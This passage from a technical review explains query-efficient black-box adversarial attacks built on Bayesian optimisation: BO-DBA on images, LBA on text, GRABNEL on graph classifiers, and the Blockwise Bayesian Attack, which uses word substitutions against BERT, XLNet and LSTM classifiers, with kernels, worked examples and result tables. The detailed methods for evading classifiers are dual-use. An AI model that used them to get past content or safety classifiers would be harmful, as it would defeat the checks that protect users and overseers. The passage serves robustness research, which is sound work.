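Shukla and colleagues examined how much of that gap comes from the coarse patterns, using a variant of the test that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. In this variant, the attack builds its patterns from smooth, low-frequency waves. At the loosest limit, the Bayesian attack fooled ResNet50 on 66.7% of images and Sign-OPT on 43.5%. Sign-OPT reached 56.0% when it searched the same wave patterns, so the patterns account for more than half of the difference. On VGG16-bn they account for nearly all of it, since Sign-OPT rose from 60.6% to 70.8% and the Bayesian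 attack reached 72.0%. The Bayesian attack still needed far fewer queries, averaging 49 per success on VGG16-bn against 908 for Sign-OPT. Again, the comparisons did not include random draws from the same patterns. These would be especially informative here, because a search with a flat objective does little more than space out its queries.

Zhang and Yu (2023), in *BO-DBA*, reject the flat objective, arguing that a Gaussian process cannot model a function that returns only −1 until the attack succeeds. Their attack measures a distance instead. A small set of parameters p generates a pattern, and the attack scales the pattern to unit length to get a direction θ. The objective is how far the image x must move in that direction before its label changes:

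g(p) = the smallest Δ > 0 for which the classifier mislabels x + Δθ

To measure g, the attack moves the image along θ in equal steps until the label changes, then narrows down the crossing point by binary search. Each query returns only a label, but together the queries give a real number, which the Gaussian process models as a function of direction. The search looks for the direction where this number is smallest. Every direction that reaches the boundary yields an adversarial example, and later examples can be closer to the original image.

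However, each data point takes several queries. If measuring one distance takes ten queries, a budget of 300 covers only 30 directions. That can be enough when a pattern has few parameters, as in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which used Bayesian optimisation to tune textures used in computer graphics for surfaces such as marble or cloud. With three such parameters and 300 queries, BO-DBA succeeded on 84% of images and changed them less than the corresponding score-based attack, which succeeded on 89%. With a resized grid of 48 numbers, its success rate fell to 29%, compared with 51% for the score-based attack of Ru and colleagues. Zhang and Yu attribute the drop to the queries used to measure distances, which left too few directions to fit the surrogate.

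### Label-only Bayesian search on text

An attack on text can use the flat objective directly, since it can score any text −1 or 0 and a kernel based on word positions can keep the queries spread out. It would work only if the permitted substitutions produced many adversarial texts, as coarse noise apparently does for images.

Distance is harder to measure in text, because text cannot move along a direction by small amounts. An attacker could instead fix an ordered list of word swaps and find how many it takes to change the label. If the whole list works on an 18-word sentence, binary search would need about five queries to find a point where the label changes. The surrogate would then model the number of swaps needed for different lists. But the label might change back and forth as swaps are added, so the search would not always find the smallest number. Many lists would also tie, because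 the number of swaps is always a whole number.

Bayesian optimisation could also build on existing label-only attacks on text. As *LimeAttack* (2023) notes, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack optimise similarity in meaning and the share of words changed, which take no queries to calculate. A surrogate would therefore have to predict whether a text still fools the classifier, which is a yes or no instead of a score. It would have examples of both to learn from, since these attacks start from a text that succeeds and their queries return both answers.

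A brief literature search turned up no label-only Bayesian attack on text, only attacks that learn from past answers in simpler ways. *TextHacker* (2022) learns the importance of each word from its attack history and uses it to guide a local search. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, come closer to Bayesian optimisation, because their attack makes a cheap calculation to decide whether a candidate deserves a query:

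1. Start from a text that fools the classifier, pick one of its changed positions at random and put in a random synonym.
2. Rate the new text by multiplying two quantities. One reflects how often that position has appeared in earlier label changes, and the other combines fluency and closeness to the original.
3. Compare this rating with that of the current text to get an acceptance probability. If the candidate fails the draw, discard it without a query.
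4. Otherwise query the classifier, and update the counts if the label is wrong.

The counts partly serve as a surrogate. They show which positions have mattered, but they do not predict the outcome for a whole text or measure uncertainty, so Guo and colleagues rely on random acceptance for exploration. An actual surrogate could use the same records to distinguish between two synonyms at one position, or to detect that two swaps work only together.

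### GRABNEL: a surrogate for graphs

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of these Bayesian attacks to search a discrete space, as an attack on text must. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and a classifier might predict whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. The attack, GRABNEL, has score-based access and usually flips edges, which means adding an edge where there is none or removing an existing one.

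Graphs in PROTEINS, one of the datasets in the experiments, have 39 nodes on average. A graph of that size has 741 pairs of nodes, and the main experiments allow up to 0.03n² flips, where n is the number of nodes, or 45 here. There are more than 10⁷² ways to choose 45 pairs out of 741.

The surrogate model takes numerical inputs, so GRABNEL uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure to convert each graph into a list of counts. Every node starts with a label, such as the type of atom. In each round, every node receives a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours. The features are the number of nodes with each label.

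In a chain of three atoms, carbon–oxygen–carbon, one round of labelling gives two nodes the label "carbon next to oxygen" and one the label "oxygen next to two carbons". Adding an edge between the carbons changes both their labels to "carbon next to carbon and oxygen", so one count falls from two to zero and another rises from zero to two. The oxygen's label stays the same. With one round, which Wan and colleagues generally used, a flip changes the labels of only the two nodes it connects or disconnects. The features therefore show what kind of place in the graph the flip altered, and flips in similar places produce similar changes. The procedure needs no training, so all the queries can go towards learning how the features affect the score.

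**The linear surrogate.** GRABNEL assumes that the attack score is a weighted sum of the features φ₁ to φ_D, plus noise:

L(G′) = α₁φ₁(G′) + α₂φ₂(G′) + … + α_Dφ_D(G′) + noise

Each weight has its own normal prior, centred on zero:

αᵢ ~ N(0, 1/λᵢ)

There can be far more features than queries, and ordinary regression would then give unstable estimates. Sparse Bayesian linear regression also estimates each λᵢ. A large λᵢ keeps the corresponding weight close to zero, so only features that help explain the scores get a substantial weight. Because the weights are uncertain, the prediction for any graph has a mean and a variance, which is all that expected improvement requires.

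Wan and colleagues preferred this surrogate to a Gaussian process because the computation it needs grows linearly rather than cubically with the number of queries. The difference is large with a budget of 40 queries per permitted flip, or 1,800 for the average PROTEINS graph.

They also tested whether the simpler linear model predicts worse than the Gaussian process. They took 20 graphs from each of three datasets, trained both surrogates on 25, 50 or 100 variants of each graph, and used them to predict the scores of 200 other variants. The errors and rank correlations were mostly similar, though the Gaussian process was arguably better on PROTEINS. The linear model's uncertainty estimates were more stable. All the variants were a single flip away from the original, where a linear approximation should be most accurate. The test therefore does not show how well the linear model would predict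 scores for graphs with many changes.

GRABNEL rarely needs such predictions because it divides the search into stages, and every candidate within a stage differs from a base graph by one flip. The attack has about 40 queries per stage. A genetic algorithm proposes the candidates by searching on the surrogate, which uses no queries. If no candidate fools the classifier, the one with the highest attack score becomes the base graph for the next stage.

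A full greedy search would query all 741 flips at each stage, whereas GRABNEL uses its surrogate to choose about 40 to try. Unlike TextFooler, it can also undo an earlier change by flipping the same pair of nodes again, and Wan and colleagues observed that it occasionally does. GRABNEL makes a further change only when the current stage fails, so its successful examples tend to have few changes.

### What GRABNEL achieved

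The main baselines were random search and a genetic algorithm, which both used the full allowance of flips from the start. Wan and colleagues also ran a staged random search, which follows the same one-flip stages as GRABNEL but picks its candidates at random. The table shows the victim model's percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The graph convolutional network (GCN) and Graph U-Net are both neural networks for graphs, and the datasets are standard benchmarks.

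| Victim model and dataset (average nodes) | No attack | Random | Genetic | Staged random | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, IMDB-M (13) | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| GCN, PROTEINS (39) | 71.7 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| GCN, COLLAB (75) | 79.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 | 49.8 | 35.4 |
| Graph U-Net, IMDB-M (13) | 55.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| Graph U-Net, PROTEINS (39) | 79.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

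The staged random search shows how much of the improvement comes from the stages and how much from the surrogate. For the GCN on COLLAB, which has the largest graphs in the table, the stages lowered accuracy to 17 points below plain random search, and the surrogate lowered it by another 14. On PROTEINS, the stages accounted for the whole improvement over random search. The surrogate also depends on the stages. A version of GRABNEL that chose all its flips at once beat random search but ended up worse than the full method, presumably because the space was too large to model.

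On PROTEINS, the surrogate's benefit is clearer when fewer edge flips are allowed. When Wan and colleagues cut the limit to 0.3% of n², about four flips on an average graph, GRABNEL reduced the GCN's accuracy to 26.4%, compared with 32.1% for staged random search. At 0.1%, or a single flip, GRABNEL reduced accuracy to 52.6% and staged random search reduced it to 60.5%. These tests are harder because the query budget shrinks with the flip limit, leaving the attacker with fewer queries as well as fewer flips.

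Wan and colleagues got similar results on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, whose graphs average 509 nodes, when they limited flips to 3% of the number of edges. Against a graph isomorphism network, which is more expressive than the GCN, GRABNEL lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 29.3%, while the genetic algorithm lowered it only to 42.4%. A greedy attack with access to the GCN's gradients did better than GRABNEL on IMDB-M, lowering accuracy to 39.3%, but much worse on PROTEINS, where accuracy stayed at 50.6%. As with word swaps, a gradient only roughly approximates the effect of a whole flip.

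The comparison with reinforcement learning used a classifier that counts the separate pieces of random graphs with 15 to 20 nodes. Each attack could flip one edge, as long as the number of pieces stayed the same. The reinforcement-learning attack, RL-S2V, first has to learn a strategy by querying the classifier repeatedly on other graphs. GRABNEL beat it with orders of magnitude fewer queries, at most 100 per graph. Random search also did well with 400 queries per graph, which is not surprising because a graph of this size has at most 190 possible flips.

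Two further tests allowed the attack to make different kinds of changes. In one, the graphs represented handwritten digits as about 75 connected patches, and the attack swapped the weights of edges. Both GRABNEL and staged random search eventually fooled the classifier every time, but GRABNEL needed 1.84 swaps on average and staged random search needed 2.54. In the other, the classifier judged whether Twitter rumours were true from the pattern of replies and retweets. The attack could add up to 5% new accounts with a limited number of connections, but could not alter existing accounts. GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third, though random search also did reasonably well on these small graphs.

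Only the counting task has rules that guarantee the correct answer stays the same. In the others, the attack relies on the limit on flips to keep the graph essentially unchanged, and the main limit is generous. PROTEINS graphs have about 73 edges on average, so 45 flips could equal more than half that number. A protein altered that much might belong to a different class, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. The single-flip results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the classifier, and the surrogate also made a clear difference there on this dataset.

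## Word substitution with the Blockwise Bayesian Attack

Lee, Moon and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that applied Bayesian optimisation to text or other sequences when they built the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA). It uses a Gaussian process that compares two sequences position by position, because words have an order and a substitution that matters at one place in a review may make no difference at another. The nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so GRABNEL can describe a graph by counting its local patterns instead.

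BBA has score-based access and searches the full product of the substitution sets. The first phase maximises the attack score, and the second reduces the number of changes. In one example from Lee, Moon and colleagues, the input is a 28-word restaurant review that begins "Food is fantastic and exceptionally clean!" The substitutes come from word embeddings. For instance, "fantastic" can become "wonderful" or "gorgeous", and "clean" can become "disinfect" or "unpolluted". BBA chose "gorgeous" and "unpolluted" and left the other 26 words unchanged. A BERT classifier then labelled the review negative instead of positive.

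### A kernel for sequences

The surrogate uses the kernel

k(s, s′) = σ_f² × ∏ᵢ exp( −1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ] / βᵢ )

where the product runs over all the positions. The term 1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ] equals 1 if the two sequences differ at position i and 0 if they agree. A position where they agree therefore contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and a position where they differ contributes exp(−1/βᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1. The signal variance σ_f² is the variance of the attack score before any query. The product of the factors is the correlation between the two scores.

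βᵢ is the length-scale of position i. With βᵢ = 9.5, changing that position multiplies the correlation by 0.9, so the surrogate predicts a similar score. With βᵢ = 1.44 the factor is 0.5, and the score could move a long way in either direction. The length-scale gives only the likely size of the effect. The observed scores show whether a particular swap helps or hurts the attack.

Giving each position its own length-scale in the kernel is called automatic relevance determination, an idea that Lee, Moon and colleagues take from MacKay (1992). *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (Doumont, Picheny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the fitted length-scales indicate how important each input dimension is. Because the kernel multiplies its factors together, the effect of one swap can also depend on the other swaps in the text. The additive kernel that Ru and colleagues used on images does not allow such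 dependence between its groups.

Under the kernel, all replacements for a word are equally far apart, so "wonderful" is as far from "gorgeous" as either is from "fantastic". Doumont and colleagues proved that kernels of this form are heat kernels on a network with one node for every possible text and a link between any two texts that differ at a single position. If heat starts at one text and spreads along the links for a fixed time, the amount that reaches another text is proportional to the kernel value for the two texts. Replacements at the same position are equally distant because each is linked to all the others.

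Doumont and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is no prior information about the options. Such information exists for words, because the embeddings that supply the substitutes also measure how close they are in meaning. If the kernel used those similarities, a query with "wonderful" could inform the prediction for "gorgeous" more than a query with a more distant word would. Switching to another formula that still only counts differing positions would probably help little. Doumont and colleagues compared seven such kernels on several optimisation problems, none of which involved attacking a model, and found almost no difference in performance.

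### Learning which positions matter

TextFooler and PWWS rank words once, using the original text, and that order can become wrong during the attack. Suppose "fantastic" alone is enough for the classifier to label a review positive. Deleting "clean" from the review then has little effect, so "clean" is ranked near the bottom. After the attack replaces "fantastic" with "gorgeous", the classifier may depend on "clean", but its rank doesn't change.

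BBA estimates the length-scales during the attack and updates them as new scores arrive. It looks for the values that are most probable given the scores so far, which means maximising

log p(v | m, β, σ_f², τ²) + log p(m) + Σᵢ log p(βᵢ) + log p(σ_f²) + log p(τ²)

As before, v is the list of observed scores, m the prior mean and τ² the noise variance. The last four terms are the log prior probabilities of the parameters. The first measures how well the parameters explain the scores, and for a Gaussian process it equals

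−½ (v − m)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (v − m) − ½ log det(K + τ²I) + constant

The first part of this expression is low if two texts have very different scores even though the kernel gives them a high correlation. The second part penalises very short length-scales, which would allow almost any set of scores and so predict none of them well.

A large change in score after a single word swap is good evidence that the word's position matters. Suppose the prior mean is −2, the signal variance is 1 and there is no noise. The original text scores −2, and replacing word 1 raises the score to −0.8. The joint probability density of these two scores is about 8.5 times as high if position 1 has a factor of 0.5 as if it has a factor of 0.9. If the score had risen only to −1.9, the factor of 0.9 would fit better, but only about twice as well. A small change is weaker evidence because the score can stay almost the same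 by chance even at an important position.

The prior on the length-scales strongly influences their estimates until there is enough evidence. Lee, Moon and colleagues give 1/βᵢ a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.61. The prior on the noise variance favours values near zero, and the priors on the mean and signal variance are uniform. Each update starts from the previous estimates and takes only three steps with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, so the length-scales adjust gradually. The attacker can compute the gradients without access to the victim model because they are gradients of the surrogate.

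A fitted length-scale still applies to the whole search space. In the restaurant review, the surrogate has to fit one length-scale for "clean" to all the queries, whether or not they contain "fantastic".

For their kernel, Lee, Moon and colleagues refer to BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation. BoTorch's current code averages the terms 1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ]/βᵢ over the positions instead of adding them, as the published formula does. Shorter length-scales can cancel the difference exactly, so both versions describe the same family of kernels. But with the same prior, changing one word of a 40-word text would leave a correlation of about 0.99 under the averaged version, compared with 0.61 under the published formula. The surrogate's prior would then give almost every one-word swap little effect, and three optimiser steps at a time might be slow to correct this.

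### A three-word example

The same two queries show how the kernel affects the choice of the next text. Suppose the text has three words, and changing them gives known kernel factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. An actual attack would need more than two queries to estimate these factors. The prior mean is −2, the signal variance is 1 and there is no noise. The original scores −2, and the text with word 1 changed scores −0.8, the best so far.

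The attack could keep that first change and add another. Candidate A also changes word 2, and candidate B also changes word 3.

Candidate A differs from the best text only at position 2, so the correlation between their scores is 0.9. It differs from the original at positions 1 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The two queried texts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. When these values go into the formulas for the Gaussian process, the original gets a weight of zero. Its correlation with A is exactly what its correlation with the best text would imply, so it adds no information. The mean and variance then reduce to

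μ(A) = −2 + 0.9 × (−0.8 + 2) = −0.92

σ²(A) = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The same thing happens for candidate B, where the relevant correlation is 0.5:

μ(B) = −2 + 0.5 × (−0.8 + 2) = −1.40

σ²(B) = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75

Both means are below −0.8 because the surrogate has been fitted to only one good score, and its predictions for new texts fall back towards the prior mean. The prediction for B falls further because word 3 is more important, and changing it makes the earlier score a less reliable guide.

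| | Candidate A (words 1 and 2) | Candidate B (words 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best text | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Predicted mean | −0.92 | −1.40 |
| Predicted variance | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Expected improvement over −0.8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Chance of fooling the classifier | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The attack queries B first because its expected improvement is slightly higher, although its predicted score is much worse. An attacker who used only the predicted mean would query A. B is also about three times as likely to reach L = 0 immediately, because a large jump is possible at word 3.

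The decision is close and depends on the length-scales. If the factor for position 2 were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the expected improvement of A would rise to about 0.132 and the attack would query A first. An error of that size is likely early in an attack, when the prior still largely determines the length-scales, so the order of the first few queries is partly due to chance.

### Dividing the sequence into blocks

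Because the kernel multiplies a factor for each position where two texts differ, their correlation falls quickly as the differences add up. With a typical factor of 0.61, two texts that differ at ten positions have a correlation of less than 0.01, so the score of one gives almost no information about the other. In a 240-word review with five options per word, nearly all of the roughly 10¹⁶⁸ possible texts differ from every text the attacker has queried in at least ten positions.

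BBA therefore divides the sequence into blocks of consecutive positions and changes one block at a time. The blocks have 40 words in the text experiments and 20 amino acids in the protein experiments. The last block can be shorter. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Rank the blocks by importance and start with the highest.
2. Keep the other blocks as they are in the best text so far.
3. Query a few random texts that differ from it only within the chosen block.
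4. Fit the surrogate to the scores recorded for this block, and use expected improvement to choose up to four new texts, each one change away from the best text. Query them and add their scores to the record.
5. Repeat step 4 until a text fools the classifier or the block's query budget runs out, then move to the next block.

If no block produces a success, the attack starts another round from the best text it has found.

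The 240-word review has six blocks of 40 words. Each block still has about 9 × 10²⁷ variants, far too many to explore fully, but this number does not grow with the length of the text. A 2,400-word article would have more blocks, each as hard to search as before. The division saves queries because the surrogate has to model only 40 positions at a time instead of all 240.

The query budget for block k, which covers the positions in the set Mₖ, is

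Nₖ = Σ ( |C(wᵢ)| − 1 ), summed over the positions i in Mₖ

which is the number of substitutes available in the block. With four substitutes per word, each 40-word block gets 160 queries, and a round over the whole review takes at most 960. A greedy pass that tries every substitute once uses the same number. BBA thus costs no more than such a pass in its first round, apart from the queries for ranking, but it can spend its queries on combinations and return to a word it has already changed.

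**Ranking the blocks.** In the first round, BBA deletes each block in turn and measures how far the attack score moves:

αₖ = | L(s) − L(s without block k) |

This takes six queries for the 240-word review, whereas deleting one word at a time, as TextFooler does, would take 240. The method in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) also removes whole stretches of text, repeatedly splitting the text in two to find the influential words. BBA does not need to find individual words at this stage, because it later uses the length-scales to find them within each block.

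Deletion is a rough guide, however. A block may matter to the classifier because of a name or a technical term that has no permitted substitutes. Removing it changes the score a great deal, but the attacker can do little with it. From the second round on, BBA ranks the blocks by what it has learned from actual substitutions:

αₖ = Σ 1/βᵢ, summed over the positions i in Mₖ

A position with a short length-scale adds a lot to this sum. If the three words in the earlier example formed a block, its importance would be 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.49. This equals minus the natural logarithm of the correlation between two texts that differ at all three positions, which is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. A block therefore ranks high if the surrogate could not predict the new score well after every word in the block was replaced.

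The second ranking needs no queries, since it uses length-scales fitted to scores that the attacker already has. Both rankings save queries when the attack succeeds in the first block it tries, because it then never uses the budgets of the other five.

### Keeping the surrogate cheap to fit

Dividing the text into blocks does not reduce the computation needed to fit a surrogate to a long record of queries. After two full rounds on the 240-word review, the attacker could have 1,920 scores. The computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of scores, and BBA refits the surrogate after every batch.

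The first remedy is to keep a separate history for each block. While BBA works on block 1, every text it queries has the same words in block 2, so those scores give no information about how the words in block 2 affect the classifier. When BBA reaches block 2, it therefore fits the surrogate only to texts it queried while working on that block. It keeps the records from the other blocks and uses them when it returns to those blocks, so it doesn't have to repeat any queries.

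Some of these older scores may be out of date because the other blocks have since changed. The kernel partly accounts for this. Its product runs over the whole sequence, so an old record has a lower correlation with the current candidates if the other blocks now contain different words.

The second remedy is to limit the size of each history. At the start of every visit to a block, BBA keeps at most Nₖ of that block's records. It picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the record whose Hamming distance to the nearest already picked record is largest. Lee, Moon and colleagues took this method, farthest-point clustering, from earlier work on Gaussian processes.

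For instance, suppose a block has three positions, with 0 marking the original element at each position and 1 and 2 marking its substitutes. The attacker has queried 000, 001, 011 and 222, and wants to keep three of them. If the random start is 000, the attacker next picks 222, which differs from it at all three positions. The third pick is 011, because it is two changes from 000 while 001 is only one. The attacker drops 001, which adds the least variety because it is a single change from both 000 and 011.

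The selection does not use the scores. It preserves coverage of the block, but it could drop a text with an unusually good score that is close to another record. The current best text is not lost, because the attack stores it separately and continues to search around it.

Together, the two measures are meant to stop the time per query from growing as the attack goes on. During one visit, a block starts with at most Nₖ records and adds at most Nₖ more, so a 40-word block with four substitutes per word never has more than 320. At the start of the third round, the surrogate for such a block is fitted to 160 records instead of 1,920. Because the computation grows with the cube of the number of records, this is about 1,700 times less work. Neither measure directly reduces the number of queries, and discarding records could make the predictions slightly worse.

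To rank the blocks for the next round, BBA still needs length-scales for all the positions, so it fits the surrogate to the selected records from every block at once. In the six-block example, fitting these 960 records takes about 216 times as much work as fitting 160. But BBA does this larger fit only once per round, while it does the smaller fits after every batch. Lee, Moon and colleagues tested these measures on two restaurant reviews that needed more than one round, one with 40 words and one with 641, and found that they clearly reduced the running time as the number of queries grew.

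### What the blocks give up

BBA can only compare texts that differ within one block at a time, so it can miss combinations of swaps across blocks. In the earlier example, two swaps each lower the score on their own but together fool the classifier. If both words are in the same block, the random texts in step 3 may contain both swaps, or the attack may add the second swap to a text that already has the first. If the words are in different blocks, BBA tests each swap while the other word is unchanged, so neither swap appears worth keeping.

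The attack can still find the pair by luck. A random text may include the first swap along with several better ones and become the best text so far. If the attack moves on before it tries restoring the original word, the first swap is still in place when it reaches the next block, and the second swap then works. Later rounds provide more such chances, but they do not deliberately search for pairs across blocks.

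Blocks of consecutive words make sense for text because words that depend on each other are often close together. But the block boundaries ignore grammar. Words 40 and 41 are in different blocks even if they form a phrase such as "not good", while words 1 and 40 share a block. Shifting the boundaries between rounds would put every pair of neighbours in the same block at some point, but it would make the separate histories harder to maintain. Proteins raise a different difficulty because the chain folds, so amino acids hundreds of positions apart can end up in contact, and a classifier may have learned to rely on them jointly.

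Lee, Moon and colleagues tested several block sizes against a protein classifier. Before the second phase, blocks of two amino acids succeeded on 94.6% of proteins with an average of 186 queries, while blocks of 80 succeeded on all of them with an average of 57. Small blocks may have missed useful combinations, but larger blocks may also have done better because they changed more positions at once. If the random texts in step 3 draw every option with equal probability, they change most of the positions in a block, so a larger block means more changes. This could fool a classifier even if the amino acids did not interact. The modification rates suggest that this played a part, since the successful sequences had 25.1% of their positions changed with blocks of 80 and 3.5% with blocks of two.

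### Reducing the number of changes

The second phase, which Lee, Moon and colleagues call post-optimisation, removes changes the attack does not need. It starts from an input that already fools the classifier and moves back towards the original, as the label-only attacks on text do, but it can also use the scores and a surrogate to decide what to try.

Suppose the successful text s_adv differs from the original s at d positions. The search considers texts that meet two conditions:

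- They differ from the original at no more than d − 1 positions, so that any success is an improvement.
- They differ from s_adv at no more than r positions. All the experiments used r = 2.

The second condition keeps the search near a text that is known to work, where the surrogate's predictions are most reliable.

With five changed words and four substitutes for each, 75 texts meet both conditions. Five restore one word and change nothing else, ten restore two words, and the other 60 restore one word and replace another changed word with a different substitute. An attack that only restored words one at a time would miss these 60. They can be useful because a substitute that raises L far enough at one position may make a change elsewhere unnecessary.

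Under these conditions the search can never change a word that is unchanged in s_adv. To add a new change and still have fewer in total, it would have to restore two other words, and the text would then differ from s_adv in three places. The procedure for picking each query seems slightly more flexible. It draws 300 random texts that are within two changes of s_adv and have at least two fewer changes than s_adv, takes the one with the highest expected improvement, and then examines every text one change away from it. The last step could introduce a change at a new position and so replace two old changes with one new one. The two-step procedure also saves computation, because the number of texts it evaluates grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas the number of texts within two changes grows with the square of the length.

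The surrogate starts with selected records from the block in which the attack succeeded. These records cover the swaps in that block but provide much less information about changes BBA made earlier in other blocks, so learning about those changes requires new queries. Expected improvement is also an imperfect guide in this phase because it favours scores higher than the best so far, while the attacker only needs a shorter list of changes that keeps L at or above zero. The mismatch is small if the first phase stopped just above zero, which will often happen because that phase ends at the first success.

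The phase has its own query budget, N_post, which Lee, Moon and colleagues set between 20 and 200 depending on the experiment. When a query finds a text that fools the classifier with fewer changes, that text becomes the new s_adv and the budget resets to N_post. The search ends after N_post queries in a row without improvement. For example, if N_post is 50 and s_adv has five changed words, a success on the twelfth query might reduce the changes to four, and the attack would then have another 50 queries to get down to three.

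Each success removes at least one change, so the second phase uses at most N_post × d queries, or 250 in this example. A larger N_post gives the search more queries to find a difficult reduction, but it also makes the run of failed queries at the end of most attacks longer, unless so few changes remain that there is nothing left to try. An attacker who cares only about fooling the classifier can set N_post to zero and stop at the first success.

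## What the Blockwise Bayesian Attack achieved on text and proteins

Lee, Moon and colleagues tested BBA on six text datasets and one protein dataset, attacking 500 randomly chosen test samples in each experiment. Four of the text datasets contain single texts to classify. AG's News has short news items on four topics, Movie Review has one-sentence film reviews, and IMDB and Yelp have longer reviews of films and restaurants. The other two contain pairs of texts. In MNLI, the classifier judges how a hypothesis relates to a premise, and the attack could change only the hypothesis. In QNLI, the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question, and the attack could change only that sentence. The protein dataset, EC50, has labels at three levels: whether the protein is an enzyme, which of six main enzyme classes it belongs to, and which of 65 subclasses.

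For text, the attack targeted an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text word by word) and two sizes each of BERT and XLNet (a pretrained network similar to BERT). The protein classifier was a variant of the LSTM. The basic LSTM design dates from 1997, BERT from 2018 and XLNet from 2019.

The baselines were PWWS, TextFooler, LSH, PSO and BAE, a greedy attack that uses BERT to generate substitutes. They draw their substitutes from different sources, so Lee, Moon and colleagues compared BBA with each baseline separately, using that baseline's substitution sets and query budget. TextFooler's sets can change as the sentence changes, so the researchers fixed them at the start, which changed TextFooler's success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

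The experiments measured attack success rate, modification rate and the mean number of queries. The mean includes queries from failed attacks and from BBA's post-optimisation.

### Results on text

The table shows a selection of the results. In each pair of figures, the baseline's comes first and BBA's second.

| Dataset and victim model | Substitutes | Baseline | Attack success rate | Modification rate | Mean queries |
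|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, BERT | WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% / 77.4% | 18.3% / 17.8% | 367 / 217 |
| AG's News, BERT | Word embeddings | TextFooler | 84.7% / 96.0% | 24.9% / 18.9% | 346 / 154 |
| AG's News, BERT | HowNet | PSO | 67.2% / 70.8% | 21.2% / 15.5% | 65,860 / 5,176 |
| Movie Review, LSTM | WordNet | PWWS | 94.2% / 94.2% | 13.3% / 13.0% | 132 / 67 |
| Yelp, BERT | WordNet | LSH | 92.6% / 98.8% | 9.5% / 8.8% | 389 / 271 |
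| Yelp, large BERT | WordNet | PWWS | 75.1% / 94.7% | 7.7% / 7.7% | 1,206 / 657 |
| IMDB, BERT | HowNet | PSO | 100% / 100% | 3.8% / 3.3% | 113,343 / 352 |
| IMDB, BERT | HowNet | LSH | 98.7% / 99.8% | 3.2% / 3.0% | 640 / 411 |
| Main enzyme class, LSTM | Similar amino acids | TextFooler | 85.8% / 99.8% | 3.0% / 2.3% | 584 / 293 |

Lee, Moon and colleagues report 52 such comparisons. BBA used fewer queries on average in all of them. Its success rate was higher in 44 and equal in eight, and its modification rate was lower in 50 and equal in two.

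BBA raised the success rate more where the baseline attack's rate was not already close to 100%. PWWS already fooled BERT on 97.6% of IMDB reviews, so BBA added only two percentage points, although it needed 449 queries instead of 1,672. Against the large version of BERT on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 68.8% of reviews and BBA on 93.9%. BAE fooled BERT on 53.7% of AG's News items, compared with 73.6% for BBA.

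Six of the eight ties were against PSO, which searches the same product space as BBA. When two different searches reach exactly the same success rate, both have probably succeeded on nearly every text for which the substitution sets allow a successful attack. If so, a better search could save queries in those tests but could hardly raise the success rate.

BBA's savings over PSO, the most striking figures in the table, mostly reflect PSO's inefficiency. On IMDB with HowNet substitutes, LSH, a greedy attack, succeeded on 98.7% of reviews with 640 queries, more than 99% fewer than PSO used. The comparison with LSH is therefore a better guide to what BBA adds. BBA used about a third fewer queries than LSH, and its success rate was one percentage point higher, even though LSH had the advantage of an attention model trained on another dataset before the attack.

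BBA averaged 5,176 queries on AG's News with HowNet substitutes. Failed attacks probably account for most of these, because BBA keeps returning to the blocks until it succeeds or its query budget runs out. If its successful attacks averaged 300 queries, the failed ones must have averaged about 17,000. A tester with a small budget would have to stop much earlier, so the reported average is a poor forecast of how many queries they would use. The paper also plots the share of successful attacks against the number of queries, and on Yelp, Movie Review, IMDB and MNLI, BBA found adversarial texts with fewer queries than the baselines did.

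Lee, Moon and colleagues seem to have run the baselines properly. On IMDB with WordNet substitutes, they measured 96.3% success with 557 queries for LSH and 97.6% with 1,672 queries for PWWS, both close to the results Maheshwary and colleagues had reported.

### Texts that only one attack fooled

An attack that also succeeds on difficult texts can have a higher average modification rate. For AG's News with WordNet substitutes, Lee, Moon and colleagues therefore also compared BBA and PWWS on the texts where both attacks succeeded.

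PWWS fooled BERT on 267 texts and BBA on 363, with 262 in common. On those 262, PWWS changed an average of 17.8% of the words and used 311 queries, while BBA changed 14.0% and used 154. The gap in words changed is much smaller in the overall averages, which are 18.3% for PWWS and 17.8% for BBA.

BBA starts each block with random texts, so its results would vary from run to run, and Lee, Moon and colleagues don't report how much. But BBA alone succeeded on 101 texts and PWWS alone on five, a gap far too wide for ordinary variation to explain. Against the LSTM, the counts were 27 and five, which is still a clear difference.

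Smaller gains are less certain. With TextFooler's substitutes on Movie Review, BBA's success rate against XLNet was 96.3% and TextFooler's was 95.0%. The difference is six texts out of 436, and another run might change it.

### Proteins and the block-size test

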